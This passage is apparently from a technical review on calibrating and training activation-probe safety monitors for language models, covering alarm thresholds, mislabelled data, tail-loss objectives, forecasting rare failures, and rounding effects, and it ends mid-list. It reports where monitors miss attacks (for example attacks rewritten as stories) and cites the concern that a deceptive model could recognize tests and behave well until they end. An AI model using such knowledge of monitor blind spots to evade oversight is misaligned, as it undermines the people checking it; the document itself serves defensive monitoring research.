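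The two linear probes in the table are the clearest evidence that pooling matters, because they use the same training method and differ only in how they combine scores afterwards. All of these probes minimize ordinary cross-entropy over examples, so the results don't show whether training on CVaR or worst-case loss over examples would lead to fewer false alarms.

Of the team's three error weights (50, 5 and 2), only the 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and the 5 for missed attacks affected the threshold, because the data for choosing it contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. The weights apply to error rates, so the 10-to-1 ratio doesn't mean that one false alarm counts ten times as much as one miss. With 100 attacks in a million exchanges, one false alarm adds 50/999,900 to the weighted error, while one miss adds 5/100, about 1,000 times as much.

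The team previously gave misses a weight of 1, which made each miss count 200 times as much, and changed the weight because too many attacks got through. The table shows the selected probe type under both weightings.

| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
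| Missed long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

If the million exchanges were all short prompts, the lower weight would produce about 4,900 fewer false alarms and eight more missed attacks. That is about 600 false alarms avoided for each extra miss, which is between 200 and 1,000, as expected when a developer moves from one weighting to the other.

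Keeping the best of 100 random starting points, instead of the median one, reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 on average, though for half the probe types the reduction was at most 0.003. Probe design mattered much more. With median starting points, the best design had an error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the averaging linear probe.

### Why planned alarm rates go wrong

A false positive rate on validation data is only an estimate, so a threshold exceeded by at most 5% of harmless validation cases can still produce a higher rate of false alarms on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 harmless cases. The true false positive rate stayed within 5% only about half the time, and cross-validation did no better.

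The threshold has to leave a margin for chance. To be 95% confident of staying within the false-alarm limit, a developer with 500 harmless cases has to set the threshold so that at most 16 of them, or 3.2%, exceed it. With fewer cases, the margin has to be larger, and below a certain number no threshold gives that confidence.

To find that number, take the strictest threshold the data can support, which is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. Now consider the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all m cases fall below that score. Each does so with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

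m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4.

The developer therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases. With 58, the chance of a bad threshold is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. A developer who wants to allow one false alarm among the validation cases needs 93. With no false alarms allowed, the minimum rises to 299 for a false positive rate of 1% and to 2,995 for 0.1%.

The cases must also be independent, which is harder to achieve for agents. Gao's browser test produced 2,237 steps, but many came from the same few task templates. Only 23 independent templates were available for setting the threshold, too few for a limit of either 5% or 10%. Gao's procedure then raised no alarms, so it had no false alarms, which the study rightly doesn't count as a success. Assumptions about how the scores are distributed can replace some of the data. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) assumes bell-shaped distributions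 for a rare cancer with only 31 cases. For a monitor, such an assumption would have to hold in the far tail, where there are few examples to check it.

A threshold set on enough cases can still produce too many false alarms if the real traffic is different. For hidden instructions, Gao set the thresholds on 100 harmless cases, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. On the harmless test cases, the two main activation-based monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% (14 of 75) and 20.0%. If both sets of cases had come from the same population, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been only 0.17%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

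A low false positive rate per step can also mean a high rate per task. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false positive rate on each step of an agent's task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, in ten steps and 64.2% in twenty. Keeping the rate for a ten-step task at 5% would require a rate of about 0.51% per step. In practice, errors within a task are rarely independent. The rate for a ten-step task can range from 5%, if the same tasks set off alarms at every step, to 50%, if no task has more than one alarm. A developer can avoid guessing by setting the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task. The number of independent cases is then the number of tasks.

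### What a new threshold can repair

A new threshold is enough only if the monitor already tends to score attacks above harmless inputs. To check this, a developer can choose the threshold that gives the planned false positive rate on the harmless test cases, then count the attacks that score above it. The result is useful for diagnosis but can't serve as a final evaluation, because the threshold was chosen on the test data. If the monitor detects attacks well at this threshold, the original threshold was the problem. Otherwise, the developer needs different training, more informative activations or a different kind of probe.

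The easiest problem to repair is a wrong estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a developer sets the threshold assuming a miss is 500 times as bad, when it is really 1,000 times as bad. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the monitor flags inputs with a probability of harm above 0.2% when it should flag those above 0.1%, so the mistake affects only inputs between these values. Xu and colleagues call the resulting loss irreducible because more training data won't remove it, but the developer can remove it by changing the threshold.

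Resetting the threshold also helps with alarms that accumulate over steps, and with longer prompts if the attacks in them still score higher than the harmless text. Separate thresholds can help when false alarms are concentrated in one type of case. In Gao's test of hidden instructions at the 5% limit, the text-based monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but on 14.3% of those that used the messaging program Slack. The Slack figure represents two cases out of 14, too few to set a separate threshold with confidence.

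The activation monitor with 18.7% false alarms on that task caught only 53% of the cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. A higher threshold could bring false alarms down to 10%, but it couldn't raise detection and would probably lower it.

The example of exploit code and false claims of authorization shows how many false alarms each objective would produce. With attacks and harmless text in the same proportions as before, the probe trained on average loss would catch 90 of the 100 attacks in a million exchanges with no false alarms. The probe trained on tilted loss at t = 2 would catch all 100, but it would also flag all genuine security work, about 111,000 exchanges. That is about 11,000 false alarms for each of the ten extra attacks caught. If every attacker switched to the rare attack, the average-loss probe would catch none of them, and the tilted-loss probe would raise about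 1,100 false alarms for each extra attack caught.

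## How mislabelled examples and outliers move each objective

A monitor has high losses both on attacks it misses and on mislabelled examples. Suppose its loss is 0.1 on each of 1,000 examples, and a wrong label then raises one loss to 10. The table shows how far each objective moves and how much weight the mislabelled example gets in the next training step.

| Measure | Before | After | Change | Weight of the bad example |
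|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.0099 | 0.1% |
| VaR at 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Group DRO, ten groups of 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.099 | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 10% |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.10 | 3.14 | 3.04 | 95% |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 10 | 9.9 | 100% |

CVaR of the worst 1% averages over a hundredth of the data, so the bad example counts 1/(1 − α) = 100 times as much as in the overall average. As the section on tail loss explained, CVaR caps this weight but tilted loss doesn't. A small t still limits the effect, so at t = 0.1 tilted loss moves by only 0.017.

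With cross-entropy, a wrong label does more damage the surer the monitor was of the correct answer. Flipping the label of an example with a loss of 0.1 raises its loss to only 2.35. A mislabelled example with a loss of 10 is one where the monitor was 99.995% sure of the correct answer, so its loss before the mistake was almost zero, which barely changes the table. Wrong labels therefore cause larger losses as a monitor gets better, and they take up more of its tail.

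### Missed attack or wrong label?

A developer can't tell from the losses alone whether high-loss examples are real attacks or bad data. Zhai and others prove a version of this in *DORO* (2021) by comparing two models. With illustrative numbers, one monitor has a loss of 1 on every example, and the other has a loss of 10 on 1% of the examples and zero on the rest. Their CVaRs for the worst 5% are 1 and 2. The first monitor is therefore better by this measure if the 1% are real attacks, but if they are bad data, the second is better because its true CVaR is zero. The recorded losses are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the losses must choose the worse monitor in one of them.

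Safety data sets contain both kinds of high loss. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for unsafe prompts and reviews a sample of its errors on five benchmarks. Some were real mistakes, such as flagging harmless prompts that used "burn it down" figuratively. But a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels, such as "safe" for prompts about lethal methods or covert poisoning. The developers were reviewing their own classifier, so they had some reason to blame the labels.

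*CourtGuard* (2026) reports that an audit changed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% of those in ToxicChat, two well-known safety data sets. The auditors changed a label only if all three agreed with the CourtGuard system's reasoning. They concentrated on content that the system had flagged as harmful although it was labelled harmless, so they would have missed many harmless texts labelled harmful. Reading the system's reasoning may also have made them more likely to agree with it.

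Safe-or-unsafe labels can contain far fewer errors than more detailed labels. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded agent sessions, five reviewers checked every session that had passed automatic filtering. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five sessions but made 165 corrections to the detailed labels of 129 unsafe sessions: 64 to the source of the risk, 67 to the way the agent failed and 34 to the resulting harm. A developer who uses such detailed labels to define groups for Group DRO could have almost every verdict right and still put many sessions in the wrong group.

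### The effect on the trained monitor

Under CVaR, random label errors push scores towards 0.50, as ambiguous inputs did in the section on average loss. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the monitor can't memorize individual examples, a monitor trained on average log loss gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − e. Training on CVaR of the worst share s lowers this to 1 − e/s, with a minimum of 0.50. With 2% wrong labels, the probability is 0.98 for the average, 0.80 for the worst 10%, 0.60 for the worst 5% and 0.50 for the worst 4% or less.

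If CourtGuard's rates applied to a whole training set and the errors were random, training on any tail smaller than about 29% would make the monitor useless. Real labelling errors are more likely to cluster in particular kinds of text, so the damage would be less uniform.

Zhai demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training cases. A small neural network trained on CVaR had lower average and worst-group accuracy than one trained on average loss, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Zhai then removed the 1,000 cases with the highest losses, in five rounds of 200. CVaR became stable and did better than average loss. When Zhai flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, CVaR became unstable and inaccurate again, while average loss got only slightly worse.

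The flipped labels are clearer evidence than the removed cases, which weren't necessarily errors. Even the best methods on this data set get only about 69% of cases right, so many of those removed were probably people whose behaviour couldn't be predicted from the available data.

### Estimating the risk of a fixed monitor

In finance, the dispute about outliers began with how to estimate the risk of a portfolio that has already been chosen. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) considered 1,000 possible losses on a portfolio of derivatives. The 99% VaR was \$8.9 million and the CVaR was \$9.3 million. Adding one loss of \$20 million would raise the CVaR by about 12% and the VaR by less than 5%. Making that loss larger would not raise the VaR any further.

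Cont and colleagues call an estimate robust if a small change in the loss distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. Moving a tiny share of the losses counts as a small change, however far they move. A weighted average of quantiles is then robust only if it gives no weight to some share of the losses at each end. A coherent measure of this kind must give the largest losses at least as much weight as smaller ones, so it can't exclude them. Cont and colleagues therefore found that coherence and robustness conflict. VaR is robust but not coherent.

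VaR is robust only where the quantile is unique. If 990 of 1,000 losses are 0.1 and the other ten are 2.0, the 99% VaR is 0.1, but one more loss of 2.0 raises it to 2.0. VaR is also not robust when an analyst estimates it by fitting a bell curve to the losses, because the effect of an outlier then grows with the square of its size.

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, replied that this definition is too crude for measuring tails. It can treat two distributions as close even when their tails are completely different, so a measure must be nearly insensitive to the tail to count as robust. Even the plain average does not qualify. Burzoni, Peri and Ruffo (2016), in *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk*, explain that whether a measure is robust depends on how one measures the distance between distributions.

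Krätschmer and colleagues proposed a graded index instead. The index of a law-invariant convex measure is 1/p, where p is the smallest power, at least 1, such that the measure is finite whenever the average of |loss|ᵖ is finite. CVaR and the average both have an index of 1, the highest possible for such a measure. Tilted loss depends on the average of exp(t × loss), which can be infinite even when the average of every power of |loss| is finite, so the formula gives it an index of 0. The maximum also has an index of 0.

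The index is a reason to prefer CVaR to tilted loss when losses can be very large. It is less useful for choosing between CVaR and the average, because both have an index of 1. The index describes how extreme the losses can be before a measure breaks down, not how far one bad example moves it. In the opening example, a wrong label moved the CVaR of the worst 1% by 100 times as much as it moved the average.

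### Choosing a monitor by its risk

Both sides of that dispute compared risk measures on the same portfolio, but a bank minimizing VaR will choose a different portfolio from one minimizing CVaR. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2019) took this into account and found that the ranking reversed. In its three investment problems, VaR generally led to choices whose risk could change sharply if reality differed slightly from the model, while CVaR generally led to robust ones.

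Suppose two monitors are compared on 1,000 examples. Monitor C has a loss of 0.1 on 950 of them and 10 on the other 50. Monitor D has a loss of 0.3 on 950 and 0.5 on 50. C has the lower VaR at the 95% level, 0.1 against 0.3, but its VaR jumps to 10 if one more example in a thousand goes badly in use. D has the lower CVaR over the worst 5%, 0.5 against 10, and one extra loss of 10 would raise it only to 0.69.

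Minimizing VaR tends to produce monitors like C. VaR ignores the worst 5% of losses, so an optimizer can lower it by letting those losses grow in exchange for lower losses elsewhere. The resulting losses jump exactly at the quantile, where even a small error in the estimated probabilities matters. In one example, Embrechts and colleagues instead minimized the highest VaR over a range of similar models. This made VaR robust, but the solution still had a small probability of a large loss.

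A developer who grades a finished monitor is estimating the risk of something fixed, so the results of Cont and colleagues apply. Training chooses a monitor by its risk, so the reversal that Embrechts and colleagues found is more relevant there. That reversal is a good reason not to train on VaR, even if estimates of VaR look stable.

The result from Embrechts and colleagues doesn't show that CVaR is robust to wrong labels. They hold the chosen position fixed and study what happens when reality differs from the model, not how bad data would have changed the choice, as it did with COMPAS. In one of their problems, CVaR also loses its robustness if a tiny share of outcomes can become arbitrarily bad, and with cross-entropy a wrong label can cause such a change. CVaR remains robust to these changes in their problem with a fixed upper limit on losses.

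### Discarding the worst losses

The method introduced in *DORO*, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization, ignores the very worst losses and trains on the next worst. In each batch it works as follows:

1. Sort the examples by loss.
2. Set aside a fixed share with the highest losses.
3. Compute the CVaR of the rest.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce it.

In the opening example, setting aside 0.1% of the data removes the loss of 10, and the CVaR returns to 0.1. The method doesn't permanently remove any examples from the data set, so an example it ignores in one step can count again in a later one.

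Zhai compared the method with average loss and plain CVaR on COMPAS, celebrity photographs and online comments. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% (69.3%) | 68.2% (68.5%) | 69.1% (69.4%) |
| Blond hair | 53.9% (95.0%) | 66.4% (82.8%) | 72.2% (92.9%) |
| Toxic comments | 64.6% (92.0%) | 63.9% (89.1%) | 68.0% (90.5%) |

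Detecting toxic comments is the task closest to what a safety monitor does. On that task, worst-group accuracy is 3.4 points higher with DORO than with average loss, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Training with DORO was also steadier than with plain CVaR, though less steady than with average loss. On the photographs, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy during training was 8.6 points for average loss, 16.8 for DORO and 21.5 for CVaR.

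These results depend on group labels, which a developer may not have. Zhai used worst-group accuracy to choose the size of the tail, the share of examples to discard and the final model. Choosing the model by average accuracy, CVaR or DORO's own objective worked significantly worse, and Zhai leaves model selection without group labels as an open problem.

DORO can also discard the failure that the developer wanted to catch by using CVaR. In the earlier example of exploit code and authorization, the probe trained on average loss gives the rare attack a score of 0.0002, which is a loss of 8.5. No other kind of text has a loss above 0.12. The rare attack makes up 1% of the data, so if training continues from that probe with a discard share of 1%, DORO's first step discards all the rare attack examples and no others. However, DORO rounds the number of discarded examples down, so a discard share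 of 1% removes nothing from a small batch of 64.

The theoretical guarantee is weak at realistic settings. It says that the worst group's average loss is at most three times the DORO objective or

3σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) / (the smallest group's share),

whichever is larger. Here ε is the share of bad data, and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With 1% bad data, a smallest group of 5% and σ = 1, the second number is 6.0. A loss of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.0025 for the right answer.

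Cont and colleagues had suggested a similar trimmed average in 2010 and showed that it is robust but not coherent. It also isn't convex, because it gives the largest losses no weight and somewhat smaller ones a positive weight. Training even a linear probe on it can therefore give different results from different starting points.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's algorithm has no proven limit on its error. They treat bad training data and changes in the data after training as separate problems. Their method, which covers models such as linear probes trained on cross-entropy, prepares for later changes by minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the probe's weights. It handles bad data by replacing the usual average of the examples' contributions to each update with an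 estimate that a small share of unusual contributions can't move far.

The method's error provably grows at most with the square root of the share of bad data, so four times as much bad data doubles the limit on the error. But the method protects against limited shifts in the activations, whereas CVaR protects against some examples becoming much more common. The method may also treat a rare attack with unusual activations as bad data.

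### Capping losses and checking labels

A developer can instead cap the loss on each example. With a cap of 2.3, the wrong label in the opening example moves the CVaR of the worst 1% by 0.22 instead of 0.99. A capped loss doesn't change when the score changes slightly, so the mislabelled example no longer affects the monitor's parameters, but neither would a real attack with a score below 0.10. Capping works especially badly with CVaR, because capped examples still take up places in the tail, and training stops if they fill it.

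A smoother bounded loss, such as the probability given to the wrong answer, doesn't reduce any example's influence to exactly zero. It still gives the most confident mistakes very little influence, as the section on tail loss showed for "risk-aware" probes. A bounded loss also can't be convex in the logit unless it is constant.

Some teams remove doubtful examples before training. *SafeLens* (2026), which describes a video-screening system, found training videos labelled as sexual content that showed none, and one labelled safe that made unverified medical claims. The team removed examples it estimated were harming training, and acknowledged that this may also have removed some correctly labelled ones.

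Having people check the examples costs more, but it adds information that the losses don't contain. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled existing safety data in two phases, with people settling disputed cases. In a data set of 10,000 examples, checking the 1% with the highest loss means reading 100 texts. Reviewers can then correct wrong labels and keep real attacks in the tail. For texts that remain ambiguous, a probability may be a better label than a forced yes or no.

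Checking only high-loss examples, however, misses errors that the monitor shares with the annotators. If both classed an attack as harmless, its loss is low and nobody will recheck it. Repeated rounds of checking would then bring the labels closer to the monitor's predictions, and its measured loss would fall even if it caught no more attacks. To find such errors, a developer also needs to check a random sample of low-loss examples, or the whole data set, as the ATBench reviewers did.

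## When the failures are too rare to appear in the data

Correcting the labels or reweighting the examples doesn't help with a kind of failure that is missing from the data. If a failure occurs in one in 10,000 exchanges, a random sample of 2,000 exchanges has an 82% chance of containing none. A developer would need about 30,000 exchanges for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### How well a sample measures its own tail

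Failures that do appear may still be too few to measure well. The CVaR of the worst 5% of 2,000 examples depends on only 100 losses. The CVaR formula shows how much uncertainty this causes. A small error in the cutoff c hardly changes the result, because the best c minimizes the formula. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the mean of max(ℓᵢ − c, 0). For n independent examples, this gives

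standard error of CVaR ≈ √[(s² + α(CVaR − VaR)²) / ((1 − α)n)],

where s is the standard deviation of the losses in the tail and (1 − α)n is the number of examples in it.

Suppose the losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The table shows what a sample of 2,000 can measure.

| Measure | Examples it depends on | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
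| CVaR, worst 5% | 100 | 4.0 | 0.14 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 20 | 5.6 | 0.32 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 2 | 7.9 | 1.0 |

Measuring the CVaR of the worst 5% as precisely as the average loss would take 39 times as many examples, or 78,000. Training on only the worst 5% of losses can also make the result depend heavily on which examples are in the sample. Investors can run into the same problem when they optimize portfolios.

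Widening the tail makes CVaR easier to estimate but less sensitive to rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 exchanges could fill a tail of at most 0.01%, and 0.01% of 2,000 examples is less than one example.

### Extrapolating from the largest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to predict the even larger ones that a bigger sample would contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to harmful answers from language models. A model that refuses a request once may comply on another try, so they estimated each query's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour. A query can then provide information about risk even if none of its sampled answers was harmful. Their method works as follows:

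1. Estimate p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share S of test queries that score at least as high. This is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, follow the line to S = 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability.

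Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts p at 0.1% for the tenth-highest score and 1% for the highest. Between those two points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −log p | Forecast p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
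| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the ten riskiest test queries, the chance of seeing a harmful answer would have been only 3%. Yet according to the forecast, a large deployment will probably include a query that fairly often produces a harmful answer.

The worst of n queries has about a 63% chance of exceeding the forecast, so the forecast isn't an upper limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that the worst query exceeds some level as 1 − qⁿ, where q is the share of queries at or below that level. At the forecast level, q is 1 − 1/n.

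Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. But their forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average, and most of the tests measured the probability of one specific answer rather than of any harmful answer.

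The method assumes that the tail is straight on this scale, that the test sample reaches far enough into it, and that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the populations differ, and noted that attackers may adapt. Searching for bad inputs avoids some of these assumptions, but it can miss failures or find ones too unusual ever to occur in use.

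### Where the forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, broke the forecast's error into parts, one of which comes from the fit itself and usually makes the forecast too high. Suppose the tail is straight, with the share of queries above a score falling by a factor of e for each extra unit. The highest score is then on average 2.83 units above the tenth highest, but the method treats them as log 10 = 2.30 units apart. The forecast therefore tends to rise too fast as the number of queries grows. Schwarzer and Niekum found this bias at essentially every setting a developer would choose, and consider it safer than forecasting too low.

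A curved tail can add to the bias or partly cancel it. When the team examined four risk scores on real chatbot conversations, the tail's shape varied widely with the score and the sample size, so no single correction would work for all of them.

The more dangerous error occurs when the test sample contains no example of a rare kind of failure. Suppose one query in 10,000 in the worked example uses a trick that succeeds 90% of the time. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test queries uses the trick. The forecast for 10,000 queries then stays at 4.6%, because it is based on the ten highest test scores and none of them comes from the trick. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 10,000 queries uses it.

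### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecasts become more accurate. Their "forecastability loss" works as follows:

1. Split a pool of tasks at random into a small test part and a larger part that stands in for deployment.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest risk scores in the small part.
3. Compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the large part, and add up the squared errors with suitable weights.
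4. Adjust the model to reduce this sum, but block any contribution that would raise the risk of a task.

The training procedure draws a new split at every step, because with a fixed split the model learned to raise the scores of particular test tasks instead of changing the shape of the tail.

In the first experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret. A few prompts optimized to extract it were almost always missing from the small part and present in the large one. Training with the new loss reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold, while ordinary fine-tuning to prevent leaks reduced it less than 20-fold. Both methods made the worst leak about equally unlikely, but the new loss changed the model's normal behaviour far less.

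The results of the second experiment, in which a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, were less clear. The forecast error fell 14-fold with the new loss and 15-fold with ordinary training. The new loss did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, when the error fell 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training. The new loss also reduced the program's worst shortfall from the best possible result more than ordinary training did. Both experiments were small, and the researchers had added the rare failures on purpose.

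Training can make the tail easier to predict without making it smaller. In an illustrative run of the password game with the restriction in step 4 turned off, the forecast before training was that the worst prompt had a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true figure was 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the true figure was 98.3%. The forecast had become accurate, but the model had become slightly worse at keeping the password secret. CVaR and worst-case training have the opposite limitation, because they aim to make the tail smaller but not easier to predict.

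### From models to monitors

These studies forecast failures of the models themselves, and nobody seems to have tested such forecasts on a monitor. False alarms look easier to forecast, since harmless traffic is plentiful and a probe gives a continuous score without repeated sampling. Suppose that, among 10,000 harmless exchanges, the fitted line puts the tenth-highest logit at 4.0 and the highest at 5.5. Extending the line suggests that one exchange in 100,000 will exceed 7.0, so a threshold of 7.0 would have an estimated false positive rate of 0.001%. Certifying that rate without assuming a shape for the tail would take about 300,000 harmless exchanges.

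Applying the method to missed attacks would require a representative sample of future attacks, which a developer rarely has. The method would also have to forecast the share of attacks that score below the alarm threshold, rather than only the lowest score. Correct labels also matter more, because one mislabelled text among the ten most extreme scores could tilt the whole line. Before using the method for either kind of error, a developer should check on a much larger sample that the monitor's tail is straight.

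### Estimating failures from the network itself

Extrapolation and search both depend on inputs that someone has run. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the AI safety research organization Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that developers should also estimate failures from a network's structure. It gives two main reasons. Users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the developer had, and a deceptive model may recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

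ARC's example is a detector that counts an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 particular directions at once. If a researcher can identify what makes the action extreme in each direction, and each cause is present 1% of the time, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No sample could measure a probability that small. But the calculation assumes the causes are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 1%, so the researcher also needs to know how the causes are related.

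If training data contain no catastrophic inputs, a sparse dictionary may never learn the directions that matter for them. ARC also proposed calculating the dictionary's training loss mathematically, over a distribution that gives such inputs some probability. This loss would still be an average, so a direction for lethality might reduce it very little. ARC left open which loss to use for more sensitivity to the tail.

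Jacob Hilton of ARC reports in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using a network's internals beat plain sampling. At the time, ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for the oversampling. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) made outperforming random sampling ARC's main goal.

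*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple networks with random weights. The method starts with a known distribution of inputs and uses the weights to calculate the approximate means, variances and more detailed statistics of each layer's activations in turn, without ever running the network on an input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations.

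The advantage is greatest for rare events. If an event has probability p, the typical error of an estimate from N samples is about √(p/N). This is larger than p once p falls below 1/N, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Wu and colleagues used their method to estimate the probability that an output exceeded a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its error was under 30% even for probabilities of about one in 570,000, a hundredth of 1/N for that many samples.

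This method is much harder to apply to real monitors. It assumes random weights, but training gives a network structure that the calculation would have to take into account. It also gets worse as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Using the estimates to train a small network to imitate another worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. A linear probe is easy to analyse by itself, but its inputs are the activations of a trained language model, so an estimate of the probe's failures would have to cover that model too. The estimate would also need a mathematical description of harmful inputs.

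The argument for looking beyond known inputs is currently stronger than the methods for doing it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to solve the problem of trained networks by recording structure as it forms during training, using that structure to improve the estimates, and then training the model to make the estimated chance of catastrophe small. But in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer says the team doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using structure to improve the estimates. ARC's *AlgZoo* says that merely matching sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

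### Training a probe on a handful of attacks

A developer who has found even a few real examples is in a much better position. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026; first presented at a workshop in 2025) tested probes that detect spam emails and dishonest answers by a language model. The study trained the probes on a few positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) and either an equal number of negative examples or all those available, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

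The table shows the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five probe types with the highest AUROC. "Caught" is the share of positives detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
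| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

Extra harmless data helped AUROC most when positive examples were scarcest, but it didn't help as reliably on a new kind of text. When the team tested the email probes on spam text messages, those trained on 1–10 positives with all the negatives caught 3.1 points less spam than those trained on balanced data. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, so subtler misbehaviour may need more examples.

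The linear probes minimized an average loss that gave the two classes equal total weight. With three spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email had about 17% of the weight. CVaR over the worst 5% of examples, without class weights, would have given all three together at most 3.4%. When a developer knows which examples are rare and important, class weights emphasize them more directly than a pooled tail loss does. The study didn't test tail losses.

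Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number of positives 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the synthetic text. Synthetic examples can add variations on a known attack, but they can't be relied on to include an attack nobody has seen.

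### When rounding changes the verdict

The same trained probe can give different verdicts on the same request because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the numerical format and on how many requests the hardware processes together. Khatri (2026) measured this effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, using 768 probes on three language models and two simple tasks, movie-review sentiment and spam.

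Only 0.076% of verdicts changed between settings when probes read the prompt, but 2.8% changed by the twentieth generated token. Most of the difference arose because rounding sometimes changed which word the language model chose, and the two runs then produced different text. Where the recorded tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. With a more precise 32-bit format, changing the number of requests processed together altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

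Aggregate accuracy hid most of these changes, because nearly as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points at the twentieth token, and AUROC barely changed. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work at low false positive rates on harder data. The problem arises after training, so keeping the best of many random starting points doesn't prevent it, but processing the generated text again under fixed settings before probing it would.

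All of Khatri's probes used cross-entropy, and no study seems to have compared how stable probes are under different objectives. The following ranking is therefore an inference. If rounding changes no loss by more than 0.01, monotonicity and translation invariance ensure that none of the objectives changes by more than 0.01 either. The weights in a training step can change much more. Suppose the two largest losses are 2.31 and 2.30, and rounding lowers the first by 0.02:

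- **Average loss** keeps the same weight on both examples.
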